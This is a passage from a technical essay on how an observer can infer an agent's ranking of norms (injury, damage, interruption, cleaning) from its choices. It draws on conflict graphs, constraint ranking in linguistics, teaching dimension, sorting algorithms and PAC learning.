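There are 18 classes of equivalent orderings when every pair of norms except interruption and cleaning can conflict. These two norms are adjacent in 12 of the 24 orderings, because they can fill the top, middle or bottom two places, in either order, with the other two norms also in either order (3 × 2 × 2). Swapping them changes no choice, so these 12 orderings form 6 classes of two. In the other 12 orderings, injury, damage or both stand between interruption and cleaning. All adjacent pairs in these orderings can conflict, so each ordering forms its own class. The total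 is 6 + 12 = 18.

The same reasoning works for any number of norms. If exactly one pair out of n norms cannot conflict, the number of classes falls from n! to n! − (n − 1)!, a loss of one class in n. *Equivalences on Acyclic Orientations* (Macauley and Mortveit, 2007) uses a version that applies to any graph. Removing a line lowers the count by the number of acyclic orientations the graph would have if the line's two end points were merged. Merging interruption and cleaning leaves three norms that all conflict, with 6 orderings, and 24 − 6 is again 18. The count can be hard to compute for large graphs, because the problem is #P-complete according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Acyclic orientation*.

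### How the remaining uncertainty varies

The classes often differ greatly in size. Suppose the only possible conflicts are injury with damage, damage with interruption, and interruption with cleaning. The lines for these three conflicts form a path. Our robot's ordering is alone in its class, because each norm outranks the next along the path. An observer who sees all three conflicts learns the entire ordering, including how the robot ranks the three pairs that never conflict.

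Another robot in the same home might rank injury above damage, interruption above damage, and interruption above cleaning. Five orderings fit those choices, so the observer can learn less about this robot, even though it faces the same conflicts.

Macauley and Mortveit work through a graph with five points in two groups, where a line joins two points exactly when they are in different groups. The graph could represent two safety norms and three courtesy norms, where any safety norm can conflict with any courtesy norm but norms of the same kind never conflict. The 120 orderings form 46 classes. Twelve classes contain a single ordering, in which courtesy and safety norms alternate from top to bottom. The two largest classes contain 12 orderings each, and these rank one whole group above the other. Although the behaviour of an agent that puts all its safety norms first is easy to describe, its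 full ordering is therefore among the hardest to determine from its choices.

Any ordering in a class can be turned into any other by repeatedly swapping adjacent norms, without changing any choice along the way. Defant and Kravitz (2020) prove this in *Friends and Strangers Walking on Graphs* using people standing in a line, where neighbours may swap places only if they are friends. One line-up can be reached from another exactly when every pair of strangers stands in the same order in both. Here, the people represent norms, and two norms are strangers if they can conflict.

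If two orderings are equivalent, the top norm in the second cannot conflict with any norm above it in the first, because the two orderings would then disagree about that conflict. Harmless swaps can therefore move that norm to the top of the first ordering. Repeating this with the remaining norms turns the first ordering into the second.

### Conflicts that stay hidden

Many situations involve more than two norms, and then the conflict graph no longer gives an exact count. The puddle, the glass and the phone call sort the 24 orderings into five classes:

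| Puddle | Glass, no warning possible | Glass, during the phone call | Orderings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum | Vacuum | Vacuum | 12 |
| Wait | Vacuum | Warn | 2 |
| Wait | Vacuum | Vacuum | 2 |
| Wait | Leave | Warn | 3 |
| Wait | Leave | Say nothing | 5 |

Damage and cleaning are the only norms that conflict in a simple choice between two options, the one about the puddle. A graph with a single line joining them has two acyclic orientations, so there are at least two classes. A second graph, with a line between every two norms that are ever on opposite sides, gives an upper limit because orderings that agree on all those pairs are linked by harmless swaps. There are four such pairs: damage with each of the other three norms, and injury with interruption. This second graph has 12 acyclic orientations, so the number of classes must be between 2 and 12.

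The class of 12 contains every ordering with cleaning above damage. A robot with any of these orderings vacuums up everything. Suppose it ranks cleaning first, then injury, then damage. Injury and damage conflict over the glass, since vacuuming it prevents an injury but harms the robot. Cleaning also favours vacuuming and ranks above both, so the robot would still vacuum up everything if injury and damage were swapped.

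In a masked conflict, two norms conflict only in comparisons that a higher norm already decides. Swapping two adjacent norms changes a comparison only if they rank the options in opposite ways and no higher norm distinguishes the options. Merchant and Prince call two orderings a border point pair if they differ by one adjacent swap and belong to different grammars. To learn whether the order of an adjacent pair can be settled, an observer should therefore look for a situation in which no higher norm distinguishes the options.

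Our robot could have a masked conflict too. Suppose that people who hear its warning sweep up the glass themselves. The interruption norm then favors silence, while the cleaning norm favors a warning. But silence would also lead to an injury, so the robot warns people whichever of these two norms ranks higher. Its warning is therefore no evidence that it interrupts people for the sake of clean floors.

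A masked conflict depends on the agent's ordering, unlike a conflict that cannot occur. If the robot ranked injury last, the same warning would show that cleaning outranks interruption.

A better option can also hide a conflict. Prince describes a choice among three options, each of which violates a different one of three constraints. The option that violates the lowest-ranked constraint always wins, so the six possible rankings give only three outcomes, and the choice never reveals the order of the top two constraints. The robot is in much the same position during the phone call, where silence breaks the injury norm, vacuuming breaks the damage norm and warning the caller breaks the interruption norm. Because it can warn the caller, it does not have to choose between an injury and damage to itself. It revealed its priority between those two norms only when it found glass and could not warn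 anyone.

### How 120 rankings give 12 languages

Riggle gives an example with five constraints on syllables. They forbid deleting a sound, inserting a vowel, inserting a consonant, ending a syllable in a consonant, and starting a syllable with a vowel. The constraints can be ranked in 120 ways, but these rankings produce only 12 different languages.

Most of the reduction comes from two problems a speaker has to solve. A vowel with no consonant before it can stay as it is, get an extra consonant, or disappear. A consonant with no vowel after it can stay as it is, get an extra vowel, or disappear. Each problem has the three-option form just described, so only the lowest of the three relevant constraints affects the outcome. Three solutions to each problem make nine languages, the number Prince and Smolensky originally found. Riggle allowed a slightly wider range of candidate forms and got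 12, so adding candidates can distinguish rankings that would otherwise produce the same language.

Prince examines one of the 12 languages in detail. It never ends a syllable in a consonant, and inserts a vowel wherever it would otherwise have to. Sixteen rankings produce it. They share only four of the ten pairwise priorities that each ranking contains:

- No deletion outranks no vowel insertion.
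- No final consonants outranks no vowel insertion.
- No deletion outranks no initial vowels.
- No consonant insertion outranks no initial vowels.

The constraint against inserting vowels never competes directly with the constraint against inserting consonants, because the two kinds of insertion solve different problems. In this language, no chain of rankings connects them either, so their order is undetermined.

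Riggle notes that some words have a different form in each of the 12 languages. A learner who hears one of these words can identify the language at once. Hearing every other word in the language would not rule out any of the 16 remaining rankings.

### Why two norms may never conflict

An observer who has never seen two norms conflict needs to know why, because the reason determines whether more observation would help and whether it is safe to leave the norms' relative priority unknown.

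Sometimes two norms logically cannot conflict. Suppose a robot has a norm against ever speaking to people and another against speaking to them while they are talking. Keeping the first norm entails keeping the second, so the robot never has to choose between them. If the two are adjacent in the priority ordering, their order makes no difference in any building, and an observer can ignore it. If a third norm ranks between them, their order can matter, but conflicts with the third norm can reveal it.

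This holds for yes-or-no norms but can fail for norms that count violations. Suppose one rule counts the minutes a car spends above 45 km/h and another counts the minutes above 60. A car that fully complies with the first also complies with the second. But one minute at 70 km/h is better than ten minutes at 50 under the first rule, and worse under the second. An observer who relied on the wording of the rules would miss this conflict.

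In other cases two norms could conflict, but the environment prevents it. For example, the norms on interruption and cleaning don't conflict while the robot speaks only to warn people of hazards. Not knowing their order is harmless as long as the environment and the robot's options stay the same, but becomes a risk when either changes.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goals from its behaviour. In that field, *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) makes a similar distinction between representational unidentifiability, which no environment can remove, and experimental unidentifiability, which observing the agent in more environments can remove. In one of its examples, an observer has to watch an agent in a second environment to learn that it values a certain place.

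Finally, the conflict may be possible in the present environment but absent from the data so far. Not knowing the priority can then do harm even if the environment stays the same, because the conflict could still occur. *The Irreducible Uncertainty of Ranking and Ordering* gives an example from language. A learner hears that speakers keep the consonant at the end of a word, although a constraint bans syllables that end in a consonant. Either a general constraint against deleting consonants outranks this ban, or a narrower one that protects the ends of words does. Both explanations fit every word the learner has heard. They can differ on a word like *takpa*, which speakers would pronounce in full if only the general constraint outranked the ban, and shorten to *tapa* if only the narrower one did.

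An observer can infer the outcome of some unseen conflicts from the ones already seen. *Hamiltonicity of graphs of acyclic orientations and acyclic polynomials* (Mühlherr and Poullot, 2026) studies which acyclic orientations differ in the direction of a single line. If all six pairs of the robot's norms can conflict, the order of damage and interruption can be reversed without changing any other priority, because the two are adjacent. An observer who has seen every conflict but that one may still not know their order. Reversing only injury and interruption is impossible, because injury outranks damage and damage outranks interruption, so an observer who has seen those two priorities does not need to see the third conflict.

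### Moving the robot to a new building

Suppose a company wants a second robot that behaves like the first. The observer has two compatible orderings and picks one of them:

injury > damage > cleaning > interruption

The true ordering has the last two norms reversed. This mistake has no effect in the original home, so the two robots would behave the same in any test there, however long.

The company then moves both robots to an office where the doors are too heavy for them, so they have to ask people to let them into a room. When everyone nearby is on the phone, asking breaks the interruption norm and waiting leaves the floor dirty. The original robot waits, while the copy interrupts a call and does so again at the next door.

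The robots and their norms are the same, but the interruption and cleaning norms can now conflict in the office. This adds a line between them to the conflict graph, and the two orderings direct it differently. If the observer had watched the original robot at one such door, the ordering would have been complete.

A change can also expose a hidden conflict. If people sweep up whatever the robot warns them about, and the robot starts pointing out spilled flour as well as broken glass, the choice between speaking and staying silent about flour depends only on interruption and cleaning, because flour poses no risk of injury. Removing an option can have a similar effect, as when the robot finds glass but its speaker is broken.

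The office could also reveal a mistake about how the robot decides. In Kasenberg and Scheutz's simulation, the penalty is 5 for an interruption and 1 for each time step the floor is dirty. Their original robot adds up these penalties, so it would accept a few steps of dirt to avoid an interruption, but not a floor that stayed dirty indefinitely. If avoiding interruptions had strict priority, the robot would wait however long the call lasted. The first three situations do not distinguish between these two ways of deciding.

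AI systems can learn the wrong goal for a similar reason. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes agents trained on game levels where the same behaviour nearly always achieves both the intended goal and a simpler substitute. In a maze game called *Cheese in the Corner*, an agent can learn to head for the corner instead of the cheese. When only 1 per cent of levels separated the two goals, training on randomly drawn levels could still produce an agent that pursued the wrong one. Training methods that favoured levels where the agent fell furthest short of the best possible score avoided the problem, mostly because they more often selected levels that separated the goals. A large set of training levels or observed choices can therefore contain very few that distinguish between the possible goals.

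### What default orders and priors add

An observer who has to name a single ordering can fill the gaps with a default order, a rule for ranking norms that the evidence leaves unranked. Recursive constraint demotion has a built-in default: it places every norm as high as the data allow. For the language with 16 rankings, it puts three constraints on the top level and two below. Only 12 of the 16 rankings fit those levels, because the algorithm adds two priorities that no form in the language supports, including one between the two constraints on insertion.

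Another way is to use a prior, which gives each ordering a probability before the observer sees any choices. Each choice then raises or lowers an ordering's probability according to how well the ordering predicted it. Equivalent orderings predict every choice equally well, so the ratio between their probabilities never changes. Suppose the observer initially considers one of the robot's two remaining orderings, the one with interruption above cleaning, nine times as likely as the other. After ten thousand phone calls in the same home, it will still be nine times as likely.

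A prior can make an assumption look like a finding. If a robot waits for the puddle to dry, leaves the glass and says nothing to the caller, five orderings fit its choices, and four of them rank interruption above cleaning. An observer who began with equal probabilities for all 24 orderings would now put the chance that interruption ranks higher at 80 per cent, up from 50. The choices ruled out 19 orderings, but the 80 per cent also depends on treating the remaining five as equally likely, which no choice in these situations can test.

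Giving every ordering the same prior probability also favours some behaviours over others. Half of the 24 orderings make the robot vacuum up everything, so that behaviour gets a prior probability of one half. It would get one fifth if the five possible patterns of behaviour were treated as equally likely instead.

Defaults and priors are still useful when somebody has to act. The company's second robot will need some ranking of the interruption and cleaning norms when it reaches a closed door. The company might rank the norm against interrupting higher because a floor can wait and an interrupted call may not be recoverable. That is a sensible reason for the second robot to follow this ranking, but it is not evidence about the original robot's ranking. The observer should therefore record the pair as undetermined and list the default separately. If the original robot later interrupts a call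 to get through a door, the company can reverse the default without re-examining any earlier observation.

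## Designing conflict situations that reveal the ordering

If an agent follows strict priority and never makes a mistake, an observer can learn its ordering from very few choices by setting up situations like the phone call beside the heavy office door instead of waiting for them to occur. The number of choices needed depends on whether the observer already suspects a particular ordering. If the agent sometimes makes mistakes, the observer needs to set up more situations.

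### Confirming a suspected ordering

Suppose the observer suspects that the robot's ordering is injury > damage > interruption > cleaning. The observer can confirm it with three comparisons: injury against damage, damage against interruption, and interruption against cleaning. If the robot keeps the higher norm each time, its choices form a chain that also determines the order of the other three pairs. In the same way, n − 1 comparisons can confirm any ordering of n norms.

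No smaller number is enough. For each adjacent pair there is a rival ordering that differs from the suspected one only by swapping those two norms. That makes n − 1 rivals, and the observer has to rule out all of them. But one comparison can rule out at most one rival:

- Under the suspected ordering, the highest norm on which the two options differ decides the comparison, and it favours the chosen option.
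- A rival predicts a different choice only if its swap puts a norm marked L above the deciding norm.
- An adjacent swap can lift only one norm above the deciding norm, the one directly below it.

The proof holds however many norms a comparison involves. It implies that a set of comparisons confirms an ordering exactly when every norm except the last decides some comparison in which the next norm down has an L. Recursive constraint demotion shows why this is enough. Every norm except the top one has an L somewhere, so only the top norm can go first. The comparisons that lower norms decide remain after it is placed, so every norm below the second still has an L and only the second can go next. The same reasoning places the remaining norms in order.

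The robot's choices about the puddle, the glass and the phone call fail this test, because interruption never decides a comparison.

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, study a teacher who knows the right answer and picks examples that rule out every other answer. Their teaching dimension is the number of examples the teacher needs in the hardest case. An observer who already suspects the correct ordering is in the teacher's position. Goldman, Rivest and Schapire, in *Learning Binary Relations and Total Orders*, found that the teacher needs exactly n − 1 examples to teach a ranking of n items, one for each pair of adjacent items. Their examples each compare two items, and the proof above extends the result to comparisons that involve many norms.

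Rankings are unusually easy to teach, since 19 examples are enough for a ranking of 20 norms. Goldman and Kearns describe a class of hypotheses in which teaching one particular hypothesis requires a separate example to rule out each alternative. If rankings were that hard to teach, a ranking of 20 norms would require 2.4 quintillion examples.

If the suspected ordering is wrong, at least one of the n − 1 answers will contradict it. Suppose the observer suspected injury > damage > cleaning > interruption. The first two answers fit, but in the third the robot keeps quiet during a call and leaves the floor dirty, so interruption outranks cleaning. Interruption could now rank anywhere above cleaning, which leaves three possible orderings. A fourth question, damage against interruption, completes the true ordering.

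Sometimes the observer has to choose from a fixed list of situations. Goldman and Kearns prove that finding the smallest set of examples is equivalent to the minimum cover problem, which asks for the fewest groups that together include every object. In general the objects would be all the wrong orderings, but by the test above, covering the n − 1 adjacent swaps is enough. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. However, repeatedly choosing the situation that rules out the most remaining swaps produces a list within a logarithmic factor of the shortest.

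### Several comparisons from one menu

A situation with two options rules out at most one swap, but one with more options can rule out several. A choice among n options gives n − 1 comparisons, which is just enough to confirm a whole ordering of n norms at once.

If the norms count violations, such a menu exists. The chosen option violates every norm once. Each rival is worse by one on some norm, better by one on the next norm down, and the same on all the others. For the robot, the menu looks like this:

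| Option | Injuries | Damage | Interruptions | Dirty rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Choosing A over B shows that injury outranks damage, choosing A over C shows that damage outranks interruption, and choosing A over D shows that interruption outranks cleaning. The weights that Kasenberg and Scheutz gave the four norms (40,000, 200, 5 and 1) also favour A, but only narrowly, since its weighted violations total 40,206 and D's total 40,210.

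This menu is much less useful for finding an unknown ordering. Only one of the 24 orderings leads to A, while six lead to B, eight to C and nine to D. An observer who wrongly suspected the ordering that leads to A would still have at least six orderings to choose from.

A single choice from a bigger menu can identify the ordering, whatever it is. Each option violates one norm zero times, another once, a third twice, and so on, and the menu includes every possible arrangement of these counts. The agent will choose the option that never violates its top norm, violates its second norm once, its third twice, and so on, so the counts in the chosen option give its ranking. Four norms require 24 options, and no smaller menu would work, because each ordering has to lead to a different choice. Riggle uses the term "global trigger" for a word that identifies a speaker's whole language in this way.

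A single menu cannot confirm an ordering of three or more yes-or-no norms, because one option would have to both violate and keep the same norm. To show that injury outranks damage, the robot must choose an option that violates the damage norm, but to show that damage outranks interruption, it must choose one that keeps the damage norm.

Two menus are enough to test every adjacent pair of norms. One tests the first norm against the second, the third against the fourth, and so on. The other tests the second against the third, the fourth against the fifth, and so on. Neither menu tests the same norm twice, so the tests within a menu don't clash.

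For the robot's first menu, suppose that broken glass lies in front of a crawling toddler, and that a caller in the next room is standing in spilled flour:

| Option | Injury | Damage | Interruption | Cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum the glass, don't disturb the caller | kept | violated | kept | violated |
| Leave the glass, don't disturb the caller | violated | kept | kept | violated |
| Vacuum the glass, ask the caller to move | kept | violated | violated | kept |
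| Leave the glass, ask the caller to move | violated | kept | violated | violated |

The robot vacuums the glass and doesn't disturb the caller. Comparing this choice with the second option shows that injury outranks damage, and comparing it with the third shows that interruption outranks cleaning. The fourth option adds nothing. In the other menu, a caller's chair is about to roll over the robot, which cannot get out of the way. The robot speaks up, so damage outranks interruption and the ordering is complete.

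Menus like these are hard to build, partly because real situations offer options the designer didn't intend. If the caller could reach the toddler in time, the robot could call for help and leave the glass where it is. That would satisfy both the injury norm and the damage norm, so the robot would choose it, and the observer would learn nothing about the two pairs the menu was meant to test.

Each alternative must also tie with the chosen option on every norm ranked above the two being tested. In Kasenberg and Scheutz's simulation, the person moves at random, so a plan that leaves glass on the floor for longer carries a higher risk of injury. That difference in risk alone could decide a comparison meant to test interruption against cleaning. Each step of vacuuming also uses two units of battery, so cleaning more now can mean dirtier rooms later.

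Every option in the menu with counted violations injures somebody, so an observer could offer it only in a simulator and would have to assume that the robot chooses the same way outside. Combining comparisons in one menu reduces the number of situations but not the number of comparisons, and three separate conflicts are usually easier to arrange.

### Discovering an unknown ordering

An observer with no initial guess about the ordering doesn't know which norms are adjacent, so they cannot test only the n − 1 adjacent pairs. If each question sets one norm against another, it has two possible answers, so k questions have at most 2ᵏ patterns of answers. If there are fewer patterns than the n! possible orderings, at least two orderings share a pattern and the observer cannot tell them apart. The observer therefore needs at least log₂(n!) questions, rounded up, in the worst case.

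Four norms can be ordered in 24 ways. Four two-answer questions give only 16 patterns of answers and five give 32, so the minimum number of questions needed to identify the ordering is five. For ten norms, the minimum is 22.

| Norms | Pairs | Comparisons to confirm | Minimum to discover | Binary insertion, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 45 | 9 | 22 | 25 |
| 19 | 171 | 18 | 57 | 64 |

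The last column refers to binary insertion, a standard sorting method that adds norms one at a time to a ranked list. It compares each new norm with one in the middle of the list, then with one in the middle of the half where the new norm belongs, and so on until only one place is left.

Here is a run on the robot, taking the norms in alphabetical order:

| Situation | The robot's choice | List so far | Orderings left |
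|---|---|---|---|
| A harmful puddle that won't dry | Leaves it | damage > cleaning | 12 |
| Broken glass, no warning possible | Vacuums it | injury > damage > cleaning | 4 |
| A caller's chair about to roll over the robot | Speaks up | interruption goes below damage | 2 |
| A caller standing in spilled flour | Keeps quiet | injury > damage > interruption > cleaning | 1 |

The glass case shows whether the injury norm or the damage norm ranks higher only because the puddle case had already shown that the cleaning norm ranks below the damage norm. Earlier answers can make a situation involving more than two norms as informative as a conflict between only two.

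The run took four questions. With this method, 8 of the 24 orderings take four questions and the other 16 take five. Three of the robot's four questions had to set adjacent norms against each other, because any questions that reveal an ordering also confirm it, and confirming it requires comparing every adjacent pair. Goldman and Kearns make the general point that discovering an answer by asking questions never takes fewer examples than teaching it.

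Questions that involve more than two norms still have only two answers, so the minimum number needed to determine the full ordering stays the same, but they can find the top norm much faster. The observer offers the agent two options, one favoured by half the norms and the other by the rest. The agent follows the top norm, so the choice shows which half contains it. The observer then splits that half in the same way, keeping the two options tied on the norms already ruled out. This finds the top norm of 20 in at most five questions. Two-norm questions take 19, because each of the other norms has to lose at least once.

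### Using what is already known

Observers usually have some earlier choices to work from. If those choices leave T compatible orderings of n norms, the minimum number of questions needed falls from log₂(n!) to log₂(T). The robot's choices about the live cable and the rolling chair left nine orderings, so three more questions might not be enough to find the right one, but four could be.

The best next question is usually the one that splits the remaining orderings most evenly. The counts for those nine orderings are:

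| Question | Orderings for each answer |
|---|---|
| Interruption or cleaning? | 4 and 5 |
| Injury or damage? | 3 and 6 |
| Injury or interruption? | 6 and 3 |
| Injury or cleaning? | 6 and 3 |
| Damage or cleaning? | 8 and 1 |
| Damage or interruption? | 9 and 0 |

The observer should start with a situation where interruption conflicts with cleaning. Testing damage against interruption would be redundant, because the robot's choice about the chair has already shown how it ranks those two.

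A question can't always split the remaining orderings evenly. Suppose the observer knows that a outranks b but knows nothing about c. Three orderings remain, and any useful question splits them one to two. According to the 1/3–2/3 conjecture, whenever the evidence forms a partial order and leaves some pair open, at least one question will keep a third or more of the orderings whichever way it is answered. Aires, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Infinite Barrier in the 1/3–2/3 Conjecture*, call it a central open problem in order theory and report progress past a barrier that had stood for over 30 years. *Balance Constants, Majority Cycles, and the Gold Partition Conjecture through Fourteen Elements* (2026) gives exact figures for the best splits in partial orders on 14 elements.

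A weaker guarantee is enough for most purposes. Jeff Kahn and Michael Saks proved in 1984 that there is always a question for which each answer is consistent with at least 3/11 of the remaining orderings. Either answer therefore rules out at least 3/11 of them, so an observer who keeps asking such questions needs at most about 2.2 times log₂(T) questions.

Finding the most balanced question means counting orderings, which can be slow. Haeupler, Hladík and colleagues (2024), in *Fast and Simple Sorting Using Partial Information*, avoid counting altogether. Their method, topological heapsort, builds the ranking from the top:

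1. Collect every norm that could come first, given what the observer already knows.
2. Ask questions to find the highest norm in this pool, and place it next in the ranking.
3. Add any norms that can now come next, and repeat.

The observer stores the pool in a heap, a data structure that reuses earlier answers to avoid repeating comparisons. Haeupler and colleagues prove that, with an extra step for long stretches whose order is already known, the number of questions stays within a constant factor of log₂(T). An observer who wants only the top few norms can stop as soon as the method has placed them.

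Haeupler and colleagues assume that the earlier evidence consists of comparisons between two items. Observed choices often support only a looser conclusion, such as "injury or damage outranks cleaning". Berendsohn extends the method to antimatroids, which describe exactly the sets of orderings that can remain after ranking conditions are applied, and works out the case of ranking conditions explicitly. The algorithm finds the norms that can join the pool by counting unsatisfied conditions, as Eisner's version of demotion does.

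This is recursive constraint demotion with questions added. Demotion puts all the available norms on one level, whereas topological heapsort asks which of them ranks highest and places only that one. With the cable and the chair, it goes as follows:

- Only injury and damage can come first. The robot ranks injury higher, so injury goes first. That satisfies the condition from the cable, and cleaning joins the pool.
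- Damage beats cleaning and goes second. That satisfies the condition from the chair, and interruption joins the pool.
- Interruption beats cleaning, and the ordering is complete after three questions.

Berendsohn proves that the number of questions again stays within a constant factor of log₂(T). This bound can fail when the observer's knowledge comes from a source other than observed choices. Suppose a manufacturer says that each robot has the factory ordering, except that its owner may have moved one norm to the top. With 20 norms, only 20 orderings are possible, so at least five questions are needed. Berendsohn shows that two-norm questions can take 19, because each answer that fits the factory ordering rules out at most one alternative.

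Questions that involve more norms avoid this problem. In the first question, one option is favoured only by the factory's top norm, and the other is favoured by half of the other norms. The robot will choose the second option only if its owner moved one of those norms to the top. Repeating this with smaller groups finds the right ordering in at most five questions.

### When only some pairs can be asked

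Binary insertion assumes that the observer can make any two norms conflict. If some pairs cannot conflict, the observer can ask only about pairs joined by a line in the conflict graph. Computer scientists call this problem generalised sorting, or sorting with forbidden pairs. They usually assume that each pair of neighbours in the true ordering can be compared, because otherwise the observer could not learn the whole ordering from two-norm questions.

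The number of possible results again sets a minimum number of questions. *Sorting Under 1-∞ Cost Model* (2015) notes that there are at most as many results as acyclic orientations of the graph. The two safety norms and three courtesy norms conflict only across the two groups, so their graph has six lines and 46 acyclic orientations. Five questions can produce only 32 patterns of answers, so in the worst case the observer has to ask about all six pairs. If all ten pairs could conflict, seven questions would be enough and three pairs could be skipped, so forbidding four pairs saves only one question.

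For large graphs, the observer can ask far fewer questions than one for every permitted pair. Ignoring logarithmic factors in all the counts that follow, Huang, Kannan and Khanna found a method in 2011 that takes about n^1.5 questions for n norms. Kuszmaul and Narayanan (2021), in *Stochastic and Worst-Case Generalized Sorting Revisited*, lowered this to about √(mn) for a graph with m permitted pairs, which helps when m is small. Behnezhad and Ferrante (2026), in *Generalized Sorting via Four-Cycles*, reduced the n^1.5 bound to about n^(4/3) for every graph. With 1,000 norms, which form 499,500 possible pairs, that is a reduction from roughly 32,000 questions to 10,000.

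In Kuszmaul and Narayanan's method, the observer predicts the order of each permitted pair from the majority of orderings still compatible with the observed choices, then tests randomly chosen pairs. Each wrong prediction rules out at least half of the remaining orderings, so the observer can make at most log₂(n!) wrong predictions. When wrong predictions become rare, the observer switches to the algorithm from *Generalized Sorting with Predictions* (2020). This algorithm starts from a predicted order for every permitted pair and takes about n log n questions, plus a number proportional to the wrong predictions. It would also suit an observer whose suspected ordering is nearly right.

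Behnezhad and Ferrante infer more from each wrong prediction. Suppose the observer expects both a and u to outrank both b and v. The observer finds that a outranks v and u outranks b, as expected, but that v outranks u. The ordering must then be a > v > u > b, so the observer doesn't have to ask whether a outranks b. In a graph with many permitted pairs, one wrong prediction can settle many other pairs in this way.

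This reduction in questions doesn't extend to lists as short as the 19 driving rules that Chang and colleagues formalised. With logarithmic factors included and a constant factor of 1, Behnezhad and Ferrante's formula gives about 214 questions, more than the list's 171 pairs. For a list that short, the observer should ask about permitted pairs one at a time and skip any whose order already follows from earlier answers.

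The assumption that all neighbours can be compared is harder to justify for norms. It fails for the robot in its first home, where interruption and cleaning are neighbours but cannot conflict. *Sorting with constraints* (Manas, 2025) gives methods that don't need this assumption and find the order of every permitted pair. One method divides the norms into groups in which every pair can conflict, sorts each group in the ordinary way, then compares the groups two at a time. For n norms in k groups, it takes about n log n + nk questions, so it works well when a few groups cover all the norms.

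All these methods use only two-norm questions, but an observer of choices can also use situations that involve more norms. To confirm the order of two adjacent norms, the observer needs only a comparison in which the higher norm decides the choice and the lower one favours the other option, whatever the norms below them favour. The broken glass example tests injury against damage in this way, even though cleaning is also at stake. An observer who cannot isolate two norms should therefore look for a situation that also involves lower-ranked norms before recording the pair as undetermined.

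## Estimating how much unplanned observation is needed

An observer who cannot set up conflicts between norms has to wait for them to arise. Suppose the robot follows strict priority without error, and the observer always knows which options it had and which norms each one violated. The observation time needed then depends on how often each conflict arises and on whether the observer wants to identify the ordering or only to predict choices.

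### Waiting for every adjacent conflict

If only two norms conflict in each situation, the observer has to see every adjacent pair in conflict, because no other evidence can determine their order. We first assume that all pairs are equally likely to come up in each situation.

The robot's four norms form six pairs, of which three are adjacent. The chance that an observation shows one of those three is 3/6, so seeing the first takes two observations on average. The chance of then seeing one of the remaining two is 2/6, so the second takes three more. The chance of seeing the last is 1/6, so it takes another six. Seeing all three therefore takes 2 + 3 + 6 = 11 observations on average.

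For n norms, the same steps give an average of

n(n − 1)/2 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n − 1)).

The sum in brackets is the harmonic sum H(n − 1). Mathematicians call the underlying problem the coupon collector's problem, after a shopper who keeps buying packets until they have every coupon in the set.

| Norms | Average number of observations | Observations for a 95% chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
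| 4 | 11 | 23 |
| 10 | 127 | about 230 |
| 19 | 598 | about 1,000 |

An observer who can design the questions needs only 9 to confirm a suspected ordering of ten norms, and at least 22 in the worst case to discover an unknown one. Unplanned observation takes more, and much of the difference comes from waiting for the last few conflicts to occur. The last missing pair takes 45 observations on average, more than a third of the total. The observer can tell when the wait is over because only one ordering is then compatible with the observed choices.

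How long the observer must wait depends largely on the rarest adjacent conflict. If a conflict has probability p in each situation, the chance of not seeing it in m situations is (1 − p)^m, which falls to 5 per cent when m is about 3/p. If injury and damage conflict in one situation in 1,000, the observer needs to watch about 3,000 situations, or 300 days at ten a day, for a 95 per cent chance of seeing them conflict at least once.

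The other adjacent conflicts add relatively little to the number of observations needed. With ten norms, even if each of the nine adjacent conflicts appeared in only one in 1,000 observations, about 5,200 observations would give a 95 per cent chance of seeing them all.

Observation can take much longer when situations involve many norms at once. Suppose that in each comparison every norm is equally likely to favour the first option, the second option or neither, independently of the others. The top two norms then oppose each other in 2/9 of comparisons. To test the second norm against the third, the top norm also has to be neutral, which happens a third of the time. Each further step down the ordering divides the chance by three. For the robot, about one comparison in 40 tests interruption against cleaning. With ten norms, about one in 29,500 tests the ninth against the tenth.

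But an observer who has the bottom two of those ten norms in the wrong order will also mispredict only one choice in 29,500. If the aim is to predict choices, waiting until that pair's order is determined would be wasteful.

### Predicting most choices

Leslie Valiant proposed a standard for this more modest aim in 1984, now called probably approximately correct learning, or PAC learning. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, set it out in general form. Applied to the robot, it has three parts:

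- Situations arrive independently, each drawn from the same probability distribution, which the observer need not know.
- The error of an ordering is the probability that it mispredicts the robot's choice in a new situation from that distribution.
- The observer wants an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the distribution and whatever the robot's true ordering.

"Approximately" refers to ε, and "probably" refers to δ, which allows for an unlucky run of uninformative situations. The sample complexity is the number of observations that suffices.

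*Learning Time Dependent Choice* (Chase and Prasad, 2018) applies this standard to an analyst who watches people choose between plans that pay out over time and cannot control which choices come up. When the analyst could ask any question, even a naive method did much better than the PAC guarantees.

The simplest way to find a sufficient number of observations is to count the orderings. Shawe-Taylor, Anthony and Biggs (1989), in *Bounding Sample Size with the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, give the short proof:

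1. Call an ordering bad if its error is greater than ε.
2. A given bad ordering predicts one random choice correctly with probability less than 1 − ε. It predicts m of them correctly with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
3. There are at most n! bad orderings, so the chance that any of them fits all m choices is less than n! × e^(−εm).
4. This is no more than δ once m reaches (1/ε) × ln(n!/δ), where ln is the natural logarithm.

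Ten norms have 3,628,800 possible orderings. For an error of at most 10 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, the formula gives 182 observations. For 19 norms, which have about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ orderings, it gives only 424, because the required number grows with the logarithm of the number of orderings.

The proof covers every bad ordering at once, so after 182 observations the observer can use any ordering that fits them, such as one from recursive constraint demotion. The proof also works for menus of any size. An observer with earlier evidence can replace n! with the number of orderings still compatible with that evidence. If 1,000 remain, 100 further observations are enough.

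### The VC dimension of rankings

Counting orderings ignores that many of them make the same predictions. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension instead measures how freely a set of hypotheses, here the orderings, can fit data. A set of comparisons is shattered if, for every possible pattern of choices, some ordering produces that pattern. The VC dimension is the size of the largest shattered set.

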